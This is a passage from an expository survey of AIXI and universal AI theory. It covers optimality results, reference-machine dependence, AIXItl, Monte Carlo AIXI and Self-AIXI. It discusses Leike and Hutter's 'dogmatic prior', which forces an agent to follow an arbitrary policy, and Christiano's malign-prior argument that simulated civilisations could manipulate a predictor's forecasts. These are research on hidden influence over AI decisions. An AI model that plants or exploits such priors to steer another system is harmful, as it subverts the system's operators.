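Hutter applies the theorem to ergodic Markov decision processes, in which what happens next depends only on the present state and the action, and some policy can keep returning to every state. A simple alternative to AIXI is self-optimising in these environments. It acts at random for a while, estimates how the environment works, and then follows the best policy for its estimate. If it runs for m steps and explores for about m^(2/3) of them, its average shortfall per step shrinks in proportion to m^(−1/3).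 Increasing the run from a thousand steps to a million raises the exploration from about 100 steps to about 10,000 and cuts the average shortfall tenfold.

The first form of the theorem compares a series of agents, each designed for a longer lifetime than the last, so it does not show that a single agent improves over time. A second form follows a single agent with discounted rewards. It shows that the agent's expected future reward approaches the best possible as time goes on, again provided that some policy can achieve this throughout the class. Hutter's proof that ergodic environments meet this condition needs a horizon that grows without limit, which discount weights of 1/k² provide but ordinary geometric discounting does not.

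A more serious restriction is that no policy is self-optimising on the class of all computable environments. Suppose an agent must choose between two doors and can't reverse its choice. In one environment, the left door leads to full reward forever and the right door to none. In the other, the rewards are swapped. The agent can't know beforehand which environment it is in, so no policy can get full reward in both. Both environments are computable, so the theorem's condition fails for the mixture that AIXI uses.

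This is why Hutter's 2012 account says that "a variant" of AIXI is self-optimising. The variant's mixture must be restricted to a class of environments where success is possible. Hutter's theorem does not prove that AIXI itself, with its unrestricted mixture, eventually behaves optimally in every ergodic environment, and Leike and Hutter later found reference machines for which this is false. Legg's thesis could be read as making that broader claim, because it states that universal agents converge to optimal behaviour wherever a general agent can.

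### As computing power grows

AIXI's definition sets no limit on computation, so more computing power would not change what AIXI does. The remaining question is whether programs with limited computing power can approach AIXI.

Leike proves that, for any margin of error, there is a program that keeps revising its choice of action and eventually settles on one whose expected reward is within that margin of the best. But no general method can tell when the program has settled. This problem arises because the environment is unknown. According to *On the Computability of AIXI*, if the environment is known and never stops producing percepts, and the discounting is computable, an ordinary program can find a nearly optimal policy. Measuring intelligence is difficult for a similar reason. Legg and Veness (2011) note in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that the universal intelligence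 score is computable only in the limit, which makes it hard to turn into a practical test.

Genewein and colleagues also report that some algorithms approximate AIXI from below and are guaranteed to improve with more computation. Brute-force versions need very rapidly growing resources for steady gains in intelligence. These results concern programs designed to approach AIXI, and do not imply that every AI system would approach it if given enough hardware. For example, a chess program with unlimited computing power would approach perfect chess but still be unable to do anything else.

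### AIXI in *From AGI to ASI*

*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind paper by Genewein and colleagues, including Hutter and Legg, examines how AI might develop after it reaches human level. It places AI systems on a continuum modelled on the Legg–Hutter score. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system at about the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) outperforms large groups of experts at virtually everything. For a sense of scale, the paper suggests comparing ASI with tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010. AIXI is the endpoint of the continuum, and ever more powerful systems could approximate it but never reach it.

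Most forecasts of superintelligence extrapolate from today's systems, which may mislead if superintelligence turns out to be very different from them. AIXI instead provides an upper bound, the highest expected reward that any agent can achieve under the universal prior. The theory behind it also limits how efficiently any system could learn from data.

AIXI is a loose upper bound for a physical machine. Genewein and colleagues separately list constraints on any real superintelligence, such as the speed of light, the energy needed for computation and the time needed for experiments. AIXI is defined as if its own computation took no time or energy, so a real system must fall short of it, but we cannot work out by how much from the limit alone.

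The paper compares the state of the theory to thermodynamics, which does not directly explain how to build a modern combustion engine. The comparison is fair about engineering, but thermodynamics also gives engineers a limit they can calculate. An engine working between 600 and 300 kelvin can turn at most half of its heat into work, and an engineer can measure how far a particular engine falls below that. Nobody can calculate AIXI's score, so nobody can say what fraction of it a given AI system has reached.

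### The case for an idealised agent

Hutter defends this remote ideal on the grounds that it is fully specified, whereas many theories of intelligence are frameworks with parts left for others to fill in. Once someone makes the few choices that AIXI's equation leaves open, the equation determines its behaviour, except when actions tie for the highest expected reward. Mathematicians can then try to settle otherwise vague questions about very intelligent agents, such as whether they would choose to die.

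Legg and Hutter also argue that it is better to define a concept in its strongest form and accept that tests of it will be imperfect. Their example is randomness. Mathematicians call an infinite sequence random if it has no significant regularity of any kind, although no one can check for every kind. If they had instead defined randomness as passing a particular list of tests, someone could construct a patterned sequence that passed them all, and it would count as random.

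AIXI also needs fewer assumptions about the world than most theories of learning. Genewein and colleagues stress that it does not require environments to be ergodic, to follow unchanging rules or to depend only on their present state. Of these assumptions, ergodicity matters most, because it amounts to assuming that an agent can recover from its mistakes. A theory that assumes this leaves out irreversible errors, such as a robot walking off a cliff, which are the ones people most want a powerful system to avoid.

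But as the two doors show, when mistakes can be irreversible, no agent can be sure of eventually doing as well as one that knew the world from the start. Restricting the theory to environments where agents can recover from mistakes restores that assurance but leaves out many environments that matter.

### Is the average taken over the right worlds?

Genewein and colleagues raise the objection to their own endpoint that average performance over all computable worlds may be the wrong measure for systems that have to be useful in this one. Under the formula, performance in an environment with a complexity of 1,000 bits can change the score by at most 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, so complete success and complete failure there give practically the same score. Legg and Hutter themselves wondered whether humans would score much higher than some machine learning algorithms, since much of the brain is specialised for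 the information that human senses provide.

Other critics object to the weights. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by performance in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Bennett (2025), in *What The F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, argues that AIXI is not a universal upper bound, because complexity depends on the machine that interprets the programs.

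But some unequal weighting is hard to avoid. According to the "no free lunch" theorems, no method does better than any other when all possible problems count equally. Some critics cite these theorems against Legg and Hutter, who reply that their score does not count all problems equally. A critic who discards the preference for simplicity therefore needs another reason to weight some environments above others.

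Genewein and colleagues reply that leaving out irrelevant worlds would require strong assumptions about ours, at least implicitly. Strictly limiting the score to tasks "of current and future human interest" would also invalidate many of AIXI's guarantees. They prefer less strict remedies, such as giving the relevant tasks more weight, choosing a different reference machine, or training an approximate universal predictor on as much data from interesting sources as possible.

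The appeal to data is a strong reply for AIXI itself. After a long history, the only programs remaining in the average are those that match everything the agent has seen. AIXI still has the highest expected reward under the updated weights, whatever the history was.

The same is not true of an agent that only comes close to AIXI's score. It may act badly after a particular history and lose almost no score if the universal prior assigns that history a low enough probability. The objection is therefore a bigger problem for the Legg–Hutter scale than for AIXI as its endpoint. One AI system could score higher than another on this scale and still do worse in every environment that either will ever encounter.

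## How much depends on where the agent starts?

A predictor with badly chosen starting weights usually recovers, because each new symbol counts against every hypothesis that got it wrong. An agent gets no such correction for actions it never takes. If its starting weights make an action look too dangerous to try, it may never collect the evidence that would correct them.

### An action the agent never tries

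In the earlier pair of environments, A always gives a reward of 0.5, while B gives 0 in environment 1 and 1 in environment 2. We now add environment 3, where A also gives 0.5, but B gives 0 and makes every later reward 0 as well. Environment 3 has weight w, and the other two share the remaining weight in the same 2:1 ratio as before.

Always choosing A still has an expected total of m/2 over m steps. Trying B first and then keeping the better action has the old expected total if the environment is 1 or 2, and nothing if it is 3, which makes

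(1 − w) · (2m − 1)/3.

This is more than m/2 only if w is below (m − 2)/(4m − 2).

| Steps (m) | B is worth trying if w is below |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.100 |
| 10 | 0.211 |
| 100 | 0.246 |
| 1,000 | 0.2496 |

The limit never reaches 1/4, so an agent with w at 1/4 or more will not try B, no matter how long it lives. In the example without environment 3, a long enough life always made B worth trying, even when environment 2 had a weight of only 1/1000. Here a longer life also increases how much the agent could lose.

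Suppose w is 1/4 and the agent is in environment 2. It chooses A at every step and collects half the reward it could have. All three environments predict a reward of 0.5 after A, so each percept multiplies their weights by the same number. After a million steps w is still exactly 1/4, even though the agent predicted every reward correctly.

Suppose someone also tells the agent, at each step, what reward B would have given. In environment 2, the first reward reported for B is 1, which rules out the other two environments, so the agent switches to B permanently. A predictor is always in this position, because it learns the outcome whatever it predicted.

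*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) describes how far a predictor can recover from a poor choice of reference machine. On a perverse machine, "ten 0s and then 1s for ever" may have a shorter program than "0s for ever", so a predictor using that machine may expect a 1 after ten 0s. Another 0 rules out that hypothesis. As the data grow, any two universal priors come to agree about the whole future of a sequence, except on a set of sequences to which both give a total probability of zero. The proof relies on the invariance theorem, which ensures that each prior gives every string at least some fixed fraction of the probability that the other gives it.

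Neth warns that computable approximations to Solomonoff's predictor, which someone could build, do not always converge on one another, because nothing guarantees that fixed fraction for them. Neth concludes that defenders of the theory can appeal to convergence or to computable approximations, but not to both. So even for prediction, the starting point's influence is certain to fade only for the ideal, uncomputable predictor.

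### The dogmatic prior

Leike and Hutter proved, in their paper on bad universal priors, that the reference machine determines how much weight the universal prior gives to environments like Environment 3, which may look contrived. For any computable policy, there is a reference machine on which AIXI will follow that policy for as long as it expects the policy to earn more than a chosen minimum reward.

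Leike and Hutter start from an ordinary universal mixture and pick a policy, such as "always choose A", and a small number ε. Then they define one extra environment. As long as the agent follows the policy, this environment gives percepts with the same probabilities as the ordinary mixture. Once the agent departs from the policy, the environment gives a reward of 0 from then on, which they call hell. The new prior gives weight 1/2 to the extra environment and ε/2 to the ordinary mixture.

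With ε at 0.01, the extra environment has about 99 per cent of the total weight. Rewards are scaled so that the best possible future is worth 1. Departing from the policy is then worth at most 0.0099, even if the ordinary mixture predicts full reward for ever afterwards. Keeping to the policy has the same value as under the ordinary mixture. If that value is more than 0.01, AIXI keeps to the policy.

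While AIXI follows the policy, it also gets no evidence against the extra environment. That environment and the ordinary mixture give every percept the same probability, so their relative weights never change. Leike and Hutter call this prior dogmatic because fear of hell makes AIXI conform to an arbitrary ideology. AIXI departs from the policy only when it expects very little reward from following it.

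The new prior is still universal. Every computable environment keeps a positive weight, and AIXI's mixture already contains hypotheses like the extra environment. On the new machine, half of all random bit strings run the extra environment, and the ordinary programs run after a short prefix. Leike and Hutter put this prefix at about 7 bits when ε is 0.01. Seven extra bits would raise the limit on a predictor's total squared error by about 2.4, but the same change of machine can determine every action AIXI takes.

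The damage can be severe even in easy tasks. Suppose the agent earns a reward of 1 for each bit of a sequence it guesses correctly, and the prescribed policy gets every third bit right. AIXI with that dogmatic prior also gets only a third right, fewer than it would by guessing at random. Given several slot machines, it can keep playing any machine that pays something forever, even if another pays more. An agent that looks only one step ahead avoids this problem in the guessing task because it ignores the later rewards it would lose in hell.

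Leike and Hutter regard the machines in their proofs as unnatural. But the naturalness test mentioned earlier, which requires a short interpreter on an agreed standard machine, would not exclude them all, even if it applied in both directions. The dogmatic machine needs only the 7-bit prefix to run ordinary programs. In the other direction, the interpreter must describe the ordinary machine, the policy and ε, which takes few bits if the policy is as simple as "always choose A". The test therefore excludes only complicated dogmas. In 2010, Markus Müller tried to avoid choosing a standard machine by weighting machines according to how easily they simulate one another, but he found that no stable set of weights exists.

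They also built a machine that makes AIXI indifferent. Suppose there are two actions and the agent will live for m steps. The machine treats the first m bits of every program as a key. At each step, the corresponding bit determines whether the machine swaps the agent's action for the other one before passing it to the rest of the program. All keys have equal weight, so in the mixture both actions lead to the same percepts with the same probabilities. Every policy is then optimal, and AIXI's behaviour depends on how it breaks ties. This machine is easier to reject than the dogmatic one, since it has no program of m bits or fewer and its designer has to know the agent's lifetime.

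### What happens to the claims of optimality

AIXI is guaranteed the highest Legg–Hutter score only if the score and the agent use the same reference machine. If the machines differ, AIXI can score almost as badly as an agent designed to minimise reward. Leike and Hutter show this by giving AIXI a dogmatic prior for a computable policy whose score is close to the lowest possible on the machine used for scoring.

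Another option is to keep AIXI fixed and change how the score weights environments. If the score gives a weight of 0.99 to an environment where AIXI's first action leads to a reward of 0 forever and any other first action leads to a reward of 1 forever, AIXI scores at most 0.01, while every agent that starts differently scores at least 0.99. A similar choice of weights can bring any computable policy, including one that does nothing, arbitrarily close to the maximum score.

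The score still ranks agents once someone has fixed the machine, but the ranking depends on which machine they chose. The claim that AIXI is the most intelligent agent therefore weakens to the claim that AIXI built on a given machine scores highest when the same machine is used to define the score. Leike and Hutter call AIXI "a relative theory" for this reason.

Pareto optimality does not depend on the weights, so AIXI has it whichever machine is used. As noted earlier, it is a weak property because every policy has it. To prove this, suppose a rival does at least as well as some policy in every environment and better in at least one. The two must act differently after some history. Leike and Hutter construct an environment that reproduces the first such history, then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent takes the policy's action and 0 forever if it takes any other. The rival does worse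 there, which contradicts the assumption. This environment is computable even if the policy is not, because a program for it needs only one finite history and one action.

In the earlier table, "always B" failed the Pareto test against the policy of trying B once and then keeping the better action. The two policies differ when the first B gives no reward, because the second policy then switches to A. We can add an environment where the first step gives no reward and the second choice fixes the reward from then on, at 1 per step for B and 0 for A. Over ten steps, "always B" earns 9 there and the other policy earns 0, so "always B" now passes the test.

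### Agents that never stop exploring

Asymptotic optimality also uses no weights. Like the self-optimising property described earlier, it compares the agent with one that knows the environment. The strong form requires the gap between the agent's expected future reward and the best possible to shrink to zero. Tor Lattimore and Hutter proved in 2011 that no agent achieves this in every computable environment. The weak form requires only that the average gap over all steps so far shrinks to zero, which allows occasional experiments that reduce reward.

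Laurent Orseau proved in 2010 that AIXI is not asymptotically optimal in all computable environments. Any agent that eventually stops exploring has this problem. Suppose it settles on option A for good. There is another environment that matches the present one in everything the agent will ever see, but where option B gives twice as much reward from some later step onwards. The agent behaves the same way there, so it keeps getting less reward than it could. Leike and Hutter attribute AIXI's failure to discounting, which leaves it too little time to explore before it has to start collecting rewards.

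Other agents do meet the weak standard, whatever the reference machine. Lattimore's BayesExp acts like a Bayes-optimal agent most of the time but adds periods of deliberate exploration. Thompson sampling picks one environment at random according to the current weights, acts for a while as if it were the real one, and then picks again. Leike proves in his thesis that its expected gap shrinks to zero.

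In the three-environment example with w at 1/4, environment 2 also has a weight of 1/4, so in each period a Thompson sampler has a one in four chance of acting as if B were best. The chance that it has tried B after ten periods is about 94 per cent. If environment 2 is the real one, the sampler learns from trying B that it gives a reward of 1, and goes on to collect twice as much reward as AIXI.

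If environment 3 is real, a Thompson sampler with periods of one step collects on average about 1.5 units of reward before it tries B, and nothing afterwards. AIXI would collect 500 in a thousand steps. The Thompson sampler still counts as asymptotically optimal, because no agent could do better once every future reward is 0. For this reason, Leike and Hutter doubt that weak asymptotic optimality is a good standard. They also object that BayesExp has to take exploratory actions that it expects to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

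Where mistakes are irreversible, more exploration does not free an agent from its starting point. An agent that relies on its prior may never try a safe and valuable action, while one that tries everything will eventually do something fatal if any available action is fatal. Whether an agent should try an action depends on how likely the danger is, and before anyone has tried it, that probability has to come from the prior or some other knowledge.

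### Does a program's intelligence depend on its interpreter?

Bennett (2023), in *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, draws a wider lesson from Leike and Hutter's result. A program is only a string of symbols until something runs it. Bennett writes f₁ for the program, f₂ for the interpreter and f₃ for the world in which the program pursues its goals. Performance depends on f₃(f₂(f₁)), so a claim about the intelligence of f₁ alone has no definite meaning. Bennett calls making such claims "computational dualism", after Descartes, who held that an immaterial mind acts on the body through the pineal gland.

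This is correct about program texts, since the same string of bits could play chess on one machine and print random characters on another. But the reference machine in AIXI's definition, unlike the interpreter that runs an agent, sets the lengths of hypotheses about the environment, and therefore their weights. Once those weights and a horizon have determined a policy (ties aside), the policy's expected reward in a particular environment does not depend on any reference machine. An agent that always chooses A earns 5 in ten steps of environment 1, whatever language we describe it in. The reference machine matters in Leike and Hutter's results because it affects which policy AIXI's equation selects and how the Legg–Hutter score averages over environments.

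Bennett proposes to remove the subjectivity by describing the mind as part of the environment and by replacing simplicity with "weakness". A rule is weaker if it is compatible with more possible behaviour, and the learner should choose the weakest rule that gets all its examples right. Bennett reports that no other criterion learns from fewer examples, assuming that all tasks are equally likely. But a fixed vocabulary determines which tasks and rules can be expressed, and changing the vocabulary changes which rule is weakest. The system that does the thinking might supply the vocabulary, which would give the choice a physical basis. Bennett's upper bound on intelligence would still depend on that system and on the assumption that all tasks are equally likely, which critics could dispute much as they dispute the universal prior.

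### Hypotheses that contain manipulators

Leike and Hutter built their threatening environment on purpose, but the universal prior might also contain a threat that nobody put there. *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* traces this idea to a 2016 blog post by Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher. The universal prior ignores how long a program takes to run, so a short program can have a high weight even if it simulates a whole universe for billions of years. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) gives the example of Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells whose few simple rules can produce very complicated patterns. Some simulated universes may contain intelligent beings, and some of those beings may want to influence our universe.

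In the comments on *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like*, Christiano tells the story from the perspective of a civilisation that discovers its physics amounts to a very small program. The civilisation realises that anyone who uses the universal prior, in any universe, is treating that program as a possible source of their data. It then arranges features of its own universe that a program might read as output, such as the most energetic events or the positions of star-sized lumps of matter. These features encode what a distant predictor's camera has recorded so far, followed by a continuation that serves the civilisation's purposes. If the predictor gives enough weight to the hypothesis that its data come from this universe, its forecasts shift when an important decision depends on them.

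The manipulators' hypothesis competes with the true one, which may be longer than it looks because it must specify the physics of the predictor's universe, the place of one particular camera in it and a way of reading the camera's bits. Christiano thinks that beings who design their output to be easy to find will need far fewer bits for that last part. Even a 1 per cent chance that a civilisation makes the attempt would be enough, since it would add only about 7 bits to the length of the hypothesis.

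The post argues that the inhabitants cannot know how their universe's program writes its output, since nothing they can observe depends on it. If the program has 80 output instructions with three possible settings each, there are 3⁸⁰ combinations, or about 127 bits of uncertainty, which no amount of intelligence will reduce. Christiano answers that the civilisation can ignore every setting it cannot influence and aim at many of the others at once, while an ordinary camera matches only a tiny fraction of them by accident. The dispute depends on which description is shorter, and neither side can calculate the lengths.

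In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, Wyeth (2025) explains why he used to reject the argument. He thought that the universal prior weighs evidence correctly, so if it gives significant weight to the possibility that we live in a simulation whose owners may interfere, we should too, and no deception is involved. He also thought that the manipulators' hypothesis was at a disadvantage because it has to describe their universe and then also pick out the predictor's planet.

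Wyeth changed his mind when he saw that the true hypothesis needs extra bits to specify that the data come from the sensors of something that makes decisions. Solomonoff's theory does not assume that the predictor is a machine in the world, so under the prior the data could come from inside a star or from a cloud of dust. Manipulators would care only about decision-makers, so their hypothesis already implies most of the missing information. It is shorter overall only if this saves more bits than it takes to describe the manipulators' physics. Wyeth cannot tell whether it does, but he no longer sees an obvious flaw in the argument.

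He still doubts the conclusion. The manipulators' universe would have to be simple, produce intelligent life fairly early and provide enormous computing power. Its inhabitants would have to care about influencing other universes, and they might have to coordinate with rival manipulators. Their hypothesis also loses weight each time they could have intervened but don't. He guesses that the universal prior "probably isn't malign" in practice.

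The loss of weight protects a predictor better than it protects an agent, because it applies to interventions that the hypothesis predicts will happen whatever the agent does. A hypothesis might instead predict that the manipulators will punish a particular action and otherwise leave the world alone. An agent that avoids the action never tests this prediction, just as an agent that always chooses A never tests environment 3. A high enough weight on the hypothesis would then determine the agent's behaviour even if the manipulators did not exist.

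### Correcting a prior with data

Wyeth does not think Leike and Hutter's theorem reveals a defect in AIXI. Any language makes some ideas short to state and others long, so choosing a reference machine amounts to giving the agent some knowledge before it starts. An agent with good reason to believe an action is fatal should avoid it. If the belief is wrong, people can correct it by giving the agent a history in which someone takes the action, and AIXI will learn from that history as it would from its own experience.

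This works in the three-environment example because a single recorded step in which B gives a reward of 1 eliminates environments 1 and 3, whatever the value of w. It also works for a dogmatic prior. The extra environment never gives a reward above 0 after a departure from the policy, so one recorded departure followed by such a reward eliminates it.

The remedy requires somebody to take the action first, and that person suffers the consequences if it really is fatal. The remedy also has to be chosen for a known prior. Leike and Hutter's theorem covers every computable policy, including one that takes exactly the recorded actions for the first n steps and then always chooses A. Nothing in the record would contradict a dogmatic prior for that policy. So for any finite record, there is some reference machine on which the remedy has no effect. A designer who knows which machine the agent uses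 can avoid this by choosing the record to suit it.

Records of other people's actions can also mislead. Genewein and colleagues note that watching someone else act may not provide enough information about causes to learn how to act. Suppose many games are recorded, two thirds in environment 1 and one third in environment 2, and the players know which environment they are in. They choose B only in environment 2, so B gives a reward of 1 every time it appears in the records. A learner that doesn't know what the players knew might conclude that B always gives 1. If it then chooses B in a new game, its reward on that step will average 0.33, when A would have averaged 0.5.

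Supplied data also matters when people compare AIXI with existing AI systems. To compare AIXI with a trained model, Genewein and colleagues would give it the same training data. They would compare AIXI without data to a model's design together with its training method, and judge both on average performance over a lifetime of learning. Many of AIXI's apparent weaknesses are those of any system that knows nothing yet. For example, an agent that had processed a library could have learned about cliffs from the text instead of by walking off one.

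But two agents with the same data can still behave differently. Suppose both use AIXI's method on the three-environment example, one with w at 0.20 and the other at 0.22. Both receive the same record of a thousand steps in which someone chose A, and both have ten steps left. The limit for ten steps is 0.211, so the first agent tries B and the second never does. If the record had included one step in which B gave a reward of 1, both would choose B every time.

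Two hypotheses that give the data the same probability keep their initial ratio of weights, however much data there is. Training data can therefore determine what an agent expects from actions whose results it has seen, or can infer from a pattern that every surviving hypothesis shares. For any other action, the choice depends on whatever else the agent starts with. For AIXI, this includes the reference machine, the prior that comes with it, and the horizon. A trained network has no explicit reference machine, but its architecture and training method also favour some continuations of the data over others. Two networks trained on the same text could agree on nearly every familiar question and still differ on whether to take a step that nobody in the text had taken.

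## Can any program that runs come close to AIXI?

The comparisons so far have ignored how much computation the agents need to calculate their weights and plans. A real agent has to choose its next action in limited time, and no program can make all of AIXI's choices, however long it runs before each one. Some programs get closer to AIXI when they have more time. Others give up part of AIXI's generality, or replace its planning with learning, to run on an ordinary computer.

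### An environment that contains the agent's program

*On the Computability of AIXI* proves that AIXI is not computable on any universal machine. Suppose some program did make AIXI's choices. Another program could then act as an environment that runs a copy of the first and gives a reward of 0 as long as the agent does what the copy does. Once the agent does anything else, the reward is 1 at every later step.

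If the copy always made the same choices as AIXI, AIXI would get 0 for ever. Its predictions about its own course would become accurate, so it would come to expect almost no reward from carrying on. But this environment is computable, so AIXI gave it some positive weight w at the start, and nothing in the history counts against it. If the best possible future is worth 1, departing from the copy's choices is worth at least w. AIXI would therefore eventually depart from them, contradicting the assumption.

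For any agent that runs as a program, there is a similar environment in which it earns nothing, while an agent that acts differently at the first step earns almost the maximum. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) makes the same point about prediction, citing Tom Sterkenburg's conclusion that no computable approximation to Solomonoff's predictor can have any of its optimality properties. This is consistent with the earlier result that computable agents can come arbitrarily close to the top Legg–Hutter score, because the environment that defeats a long program can have a very small weight in that score. A guarantee for every computable environment must hold in that environment too, regardless of its weight.

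### Approaching a value from below

Some incomputable quantities are easier to approximate than others. One of the easier ones is Solomonoff's M(x), the probability that a random program's output begins with x. To estimate it, a computer can run all programs in turn, a few steps at a time, and add 2^(−length) to a total whenever one of them produces x. The total never falls, and it converges to M(x). But nobody can tell how close it is at a given moment, because a short program that hasn't produced x yet may still do so later.

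The probability that the next bit is 1 is harder to estimate, because it is a ratio of two such totals. Suppose the programs found so far give x a weight of 2/32, half of it from programs that continue with a 1. The estimate is 0.5. A new program with weight 2/32 then continues x with a 0, which lowers the estimate to 0.25. A slower program with weight 4/32 continues it with a 1, which raises the estimate to 0.625. The estimate eventually converges, but it can rise or fall before then, so it is not even a lower bound.

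Mathematicians call a quantity limit computable if some program's estimates eventually settle on it. Leike and Hutter argue that an ideal agent must be limit computable, because otherwise no ordinary program could approach it and it would be useless as a guide to practical research. AIXI has two difficulties meeting this standard.

Ties are one obstacle. If two actions are worth exactly 0.5, a program's estimates for both may approach 0.5 without either action staying ahead, so its preferred action may keep changing forever. A program that accepts a small loss can avoid this by switching only when the other action is ahead by a fixed margin, which limits it to a finite number of switches.

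The other difficulty is that the future has no end. Hutter's original definition for an agent with no final step counts only the rewards in futures where percepts never stop. Leike and Hutter describe a case in which one action gives a reward of 1, after which there are no more percepts, and another gives 0.01 and then zeros forever. The definition assigns the first action a value of zero, so the agent takes 0.01 instead of 1. To apply the definition, a program would also have to estimate the total weight of environments that never stop producing percepts. That estimate can fall as the program looks further ahead and rise as it computes for longer, and there may be no way to make it settle.

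Leike and Hutter therefore count every reward received, whether or not the percepts later stop. Their results for the different versions are:

| Agent | Exact AIXI | AIXI within a small margin |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed lifetime | Not computable, and no general method of approaching it is known | A program can approach it |
| No final step, only endless futures count | On some machines, no program can approach it | On some machines, no program can approach it |
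| No final step, all rewards count | Not computable, and no general method of approaching it is known | A program can approach it |

In 2003 Hutter wrote that an algorithm's outputs eventually converge to AIXI's exact action. The later analysis supports this for a fixed lifetime when no actions tie. Hutter also warned that the convergence is extremely slow and has no direct practical use.

### AIXItl and the search through short programs

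Hutter's response to AIXI's computational demands was AIXItl, an agent meant to do at least as well as any program of at most l bits that spends at most t steps of computation on each action. Dropping long and slow environments from AIXI's mixture and planning as before would not be enough, because the agent would still have to search every possible future. In chess, Hutter points out, such an agent would be sure to outdo only players that rely on exhaustive search within the time t, and they play very badly.

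AIXItl searches through agents instead of environments. Each candidate program outputs an action and an estimate of the future reward it would get, under the universal mixture, if it stayed in control. The estimate may be too low but must never be too high. The algorithm has four steps:

1. Go through every string up to a chosen length and keep those that are valid proofs that some program never overestimates its own future reward.
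2. Discard the programs longer than l bits.
3. Run each remaining program for up to t steps of computation. If it has not answered by then, set its estimate to 0.
4. Take the action that comes with the highest estimate, receive the next percept, and return to step 3.

Choosing each action takes time on the order of t · 2^l. For l = 100, which is about twelve characters of text, 2^l is roughly 1.3 × 10³⁰. If each program gets one second, a machine that runs a billion billion of them at once needs about 40,000 years to choose one action. The search for proofs happens only once, but Hutter expects the proofs to be much longer than the programs. With proofs of 1,000 bits, the search takes on the order of 10³⁰⁷ steps.

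Hutter proves that AIXItl's reward estimate is always at least as high as that of any program within the limits that has a short enough proof that it never overestimates its reward. The theorem compares these estimates, not the rewards the programs earn. AIXItl chooses a mediocre program with a provable estimate of 0.2 over a brilliant one with a provable estimate of only 0.1. It excludes a program that never overestimates if the proof of this is too long or doesn't exist. AIXItl may also change programs at every step, so each one has to continue from situations that others created, which Hutter compares to taking over someone else's game of chess.

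Hutter acknowledges that AIXItl is impractical but argues that it reduces the problem of AI to computational questions. The reduction leaves out how to find a good program without trying every program, which is most of what AI researchers work on.

### The Monte Carlo version

*A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2009, journal version 2011) describes a version of AIXI that could play games on a workstation. Veness, Ng and colleagues built it by keeping the form of AIXI's equation and replacing the two parts that required the most computation.

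The agent considers suffix trees instead of all computable environments. A suffix tree predicts the next bit from the most recent ones. One tree might use only the last bit, while another uses the last bit if it is a 1 and the last three if it is a 0. There are 458,330 such trees even with a limit of five bits, and Veness and colleagues allowed up to 96 bits. Context tree weighting averages the predictions of all the trees, giving simpler ones more weight, and its running time grows only in proportion to the limit.

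The agent simulates a sample of possible futures instead of all of them, typically 500 per action during training, and looks between 2 and 12 steps ahead. Looking so few steps ahead misses most of the benefit of exploring, so Veness and colleagues also made the agent act at random some of the time, which AIXI never does.

They tested it on eight small games. In Tiger, for example, a tiger is behind one of two doors and gold is behind the other. The agent loses 100 points for opening the tiger's door and earns 10 for finding the gold. It can also listen for the tiger, which loses 1 point and gives the right answer 85 per cent of the time. In Extended Tiger the gold is worth 30 points, but the agent can hear the tiger only while seated and must stand up before it can open a door.

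| Game | Steps of experience | Search time per step | Average reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-cell maze | 5,000 | 0.1 s | 0.50 |
| Cheese maze | 2,500 | 0.5 s | 1.28 |
| Tiger | 25,000 | 10.6 s | 1.12 |
| Extended Tiger | 50,000 | 12.6 s | 3.97 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 25,000 | 0.3 s | 0.24 |
| Noughts and crosses | 500,000 | 4.1 s | 0.60 |
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 10,000 | 2.5 s | 0.25 |
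| Kuhn poker (three cards) | 5,000,000 | 0.1 s | 0.06 |

Veness and colleagues describe these results as optimal or nearly optimal. In Kuhn poker, for instance, the best possible average against this opponent is 1/18, or about 0.056. They also tested the agent on a version of Pacman in which it could not see the whole maze. It learned to avoid walls, look for food and run from ghosts, but not to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill.

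This was an impressive range for one program at the time, but a small part of what AIXI covers. Each step of Pacman takes 26 bits, so a 96-bit context holds fewer than four steps. If an environment repeated what happened a thousand steps earlier, AIXI would soon learn the pattern, but these trees could not represent it however much experience they had. The theoretical guarantees therefore apply to environments that follow fixed rules and depend on a limited amount of recent history.

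### Learning in place of planning

AIXI's planning is also wasteful, because it works through much the same futures at every step. MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, saves some of this work by training a network to predict the moves its search will favour. *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, 2023) introduced Self-AIXI, which takes the idea further and does without the search.

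Self-AIXI has a mixture of environments, like AIXI, and also a mixture of policies, which it uses to predict its own actions. It values each available action by assuming it will then behave as the policy mixture predicts, and takes the action with the highest value.

In a game of two moves, repeated forever, opening with X earns 0.3 whatever the second move is. Opening with Y earns 1 if the second move is also Y, and otherwise nothing. If Self-AIXI predicts that it would play the second Y half of the time, it values opening with Y at 0.5, which is more than 0.3, so it opens with Y. At the second move, it compares 1 with 0 and plays Y again. It learns from this to expect the second Y, and its estimate of the value of opening with Y rises towards 1, the value AIXI would have found by planning.

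But suppose it initially expects to play the second Y only 20 per cent of the time. Opening with Y then looks worth 0.2, so it opens with X. It never reaches the position where it would discover its mistake about itself, and may go on earning 0.3 for ever.

Catt and colleagues prove that Self-AIXI's expected future reward approaches AIXI's, under assumptions that exclude this case. They assume that the first mixture contains the true environment and that the second contains Self-AIXI's own policy. They also assume that the agent is "sensible off-policy", which means roughly that its shortfall from the best policy is not much larger after an action it avoids than after one it takes. They conjecture that this last assumption holds except in exotic cases. In their experiments, a computable version of Self-AIXI did better than a similar approximation of AIXI in three environments and equally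 well in two.

Kim and Lee consider the off-policy assumption unjustified and show that occasional random actions make it unnecessary. In the two-move game, a random opening with Y would start correcting the agent's prediction. However, Self-AIXI then comes only within some margin of optimal behaviour, because it never stops making random moves.

Their own agent, AIQI (February 2026), predicts the total discounted reward over the next H steps without using a model of the environment. That total is not known until H steps later, so AIQI inserts it into the history only at every Nth step, where N is at least H. It then predicts the next total much as Solomonoff's predictor would predict the next symbol. N predictors take turns, so one is available at every step.

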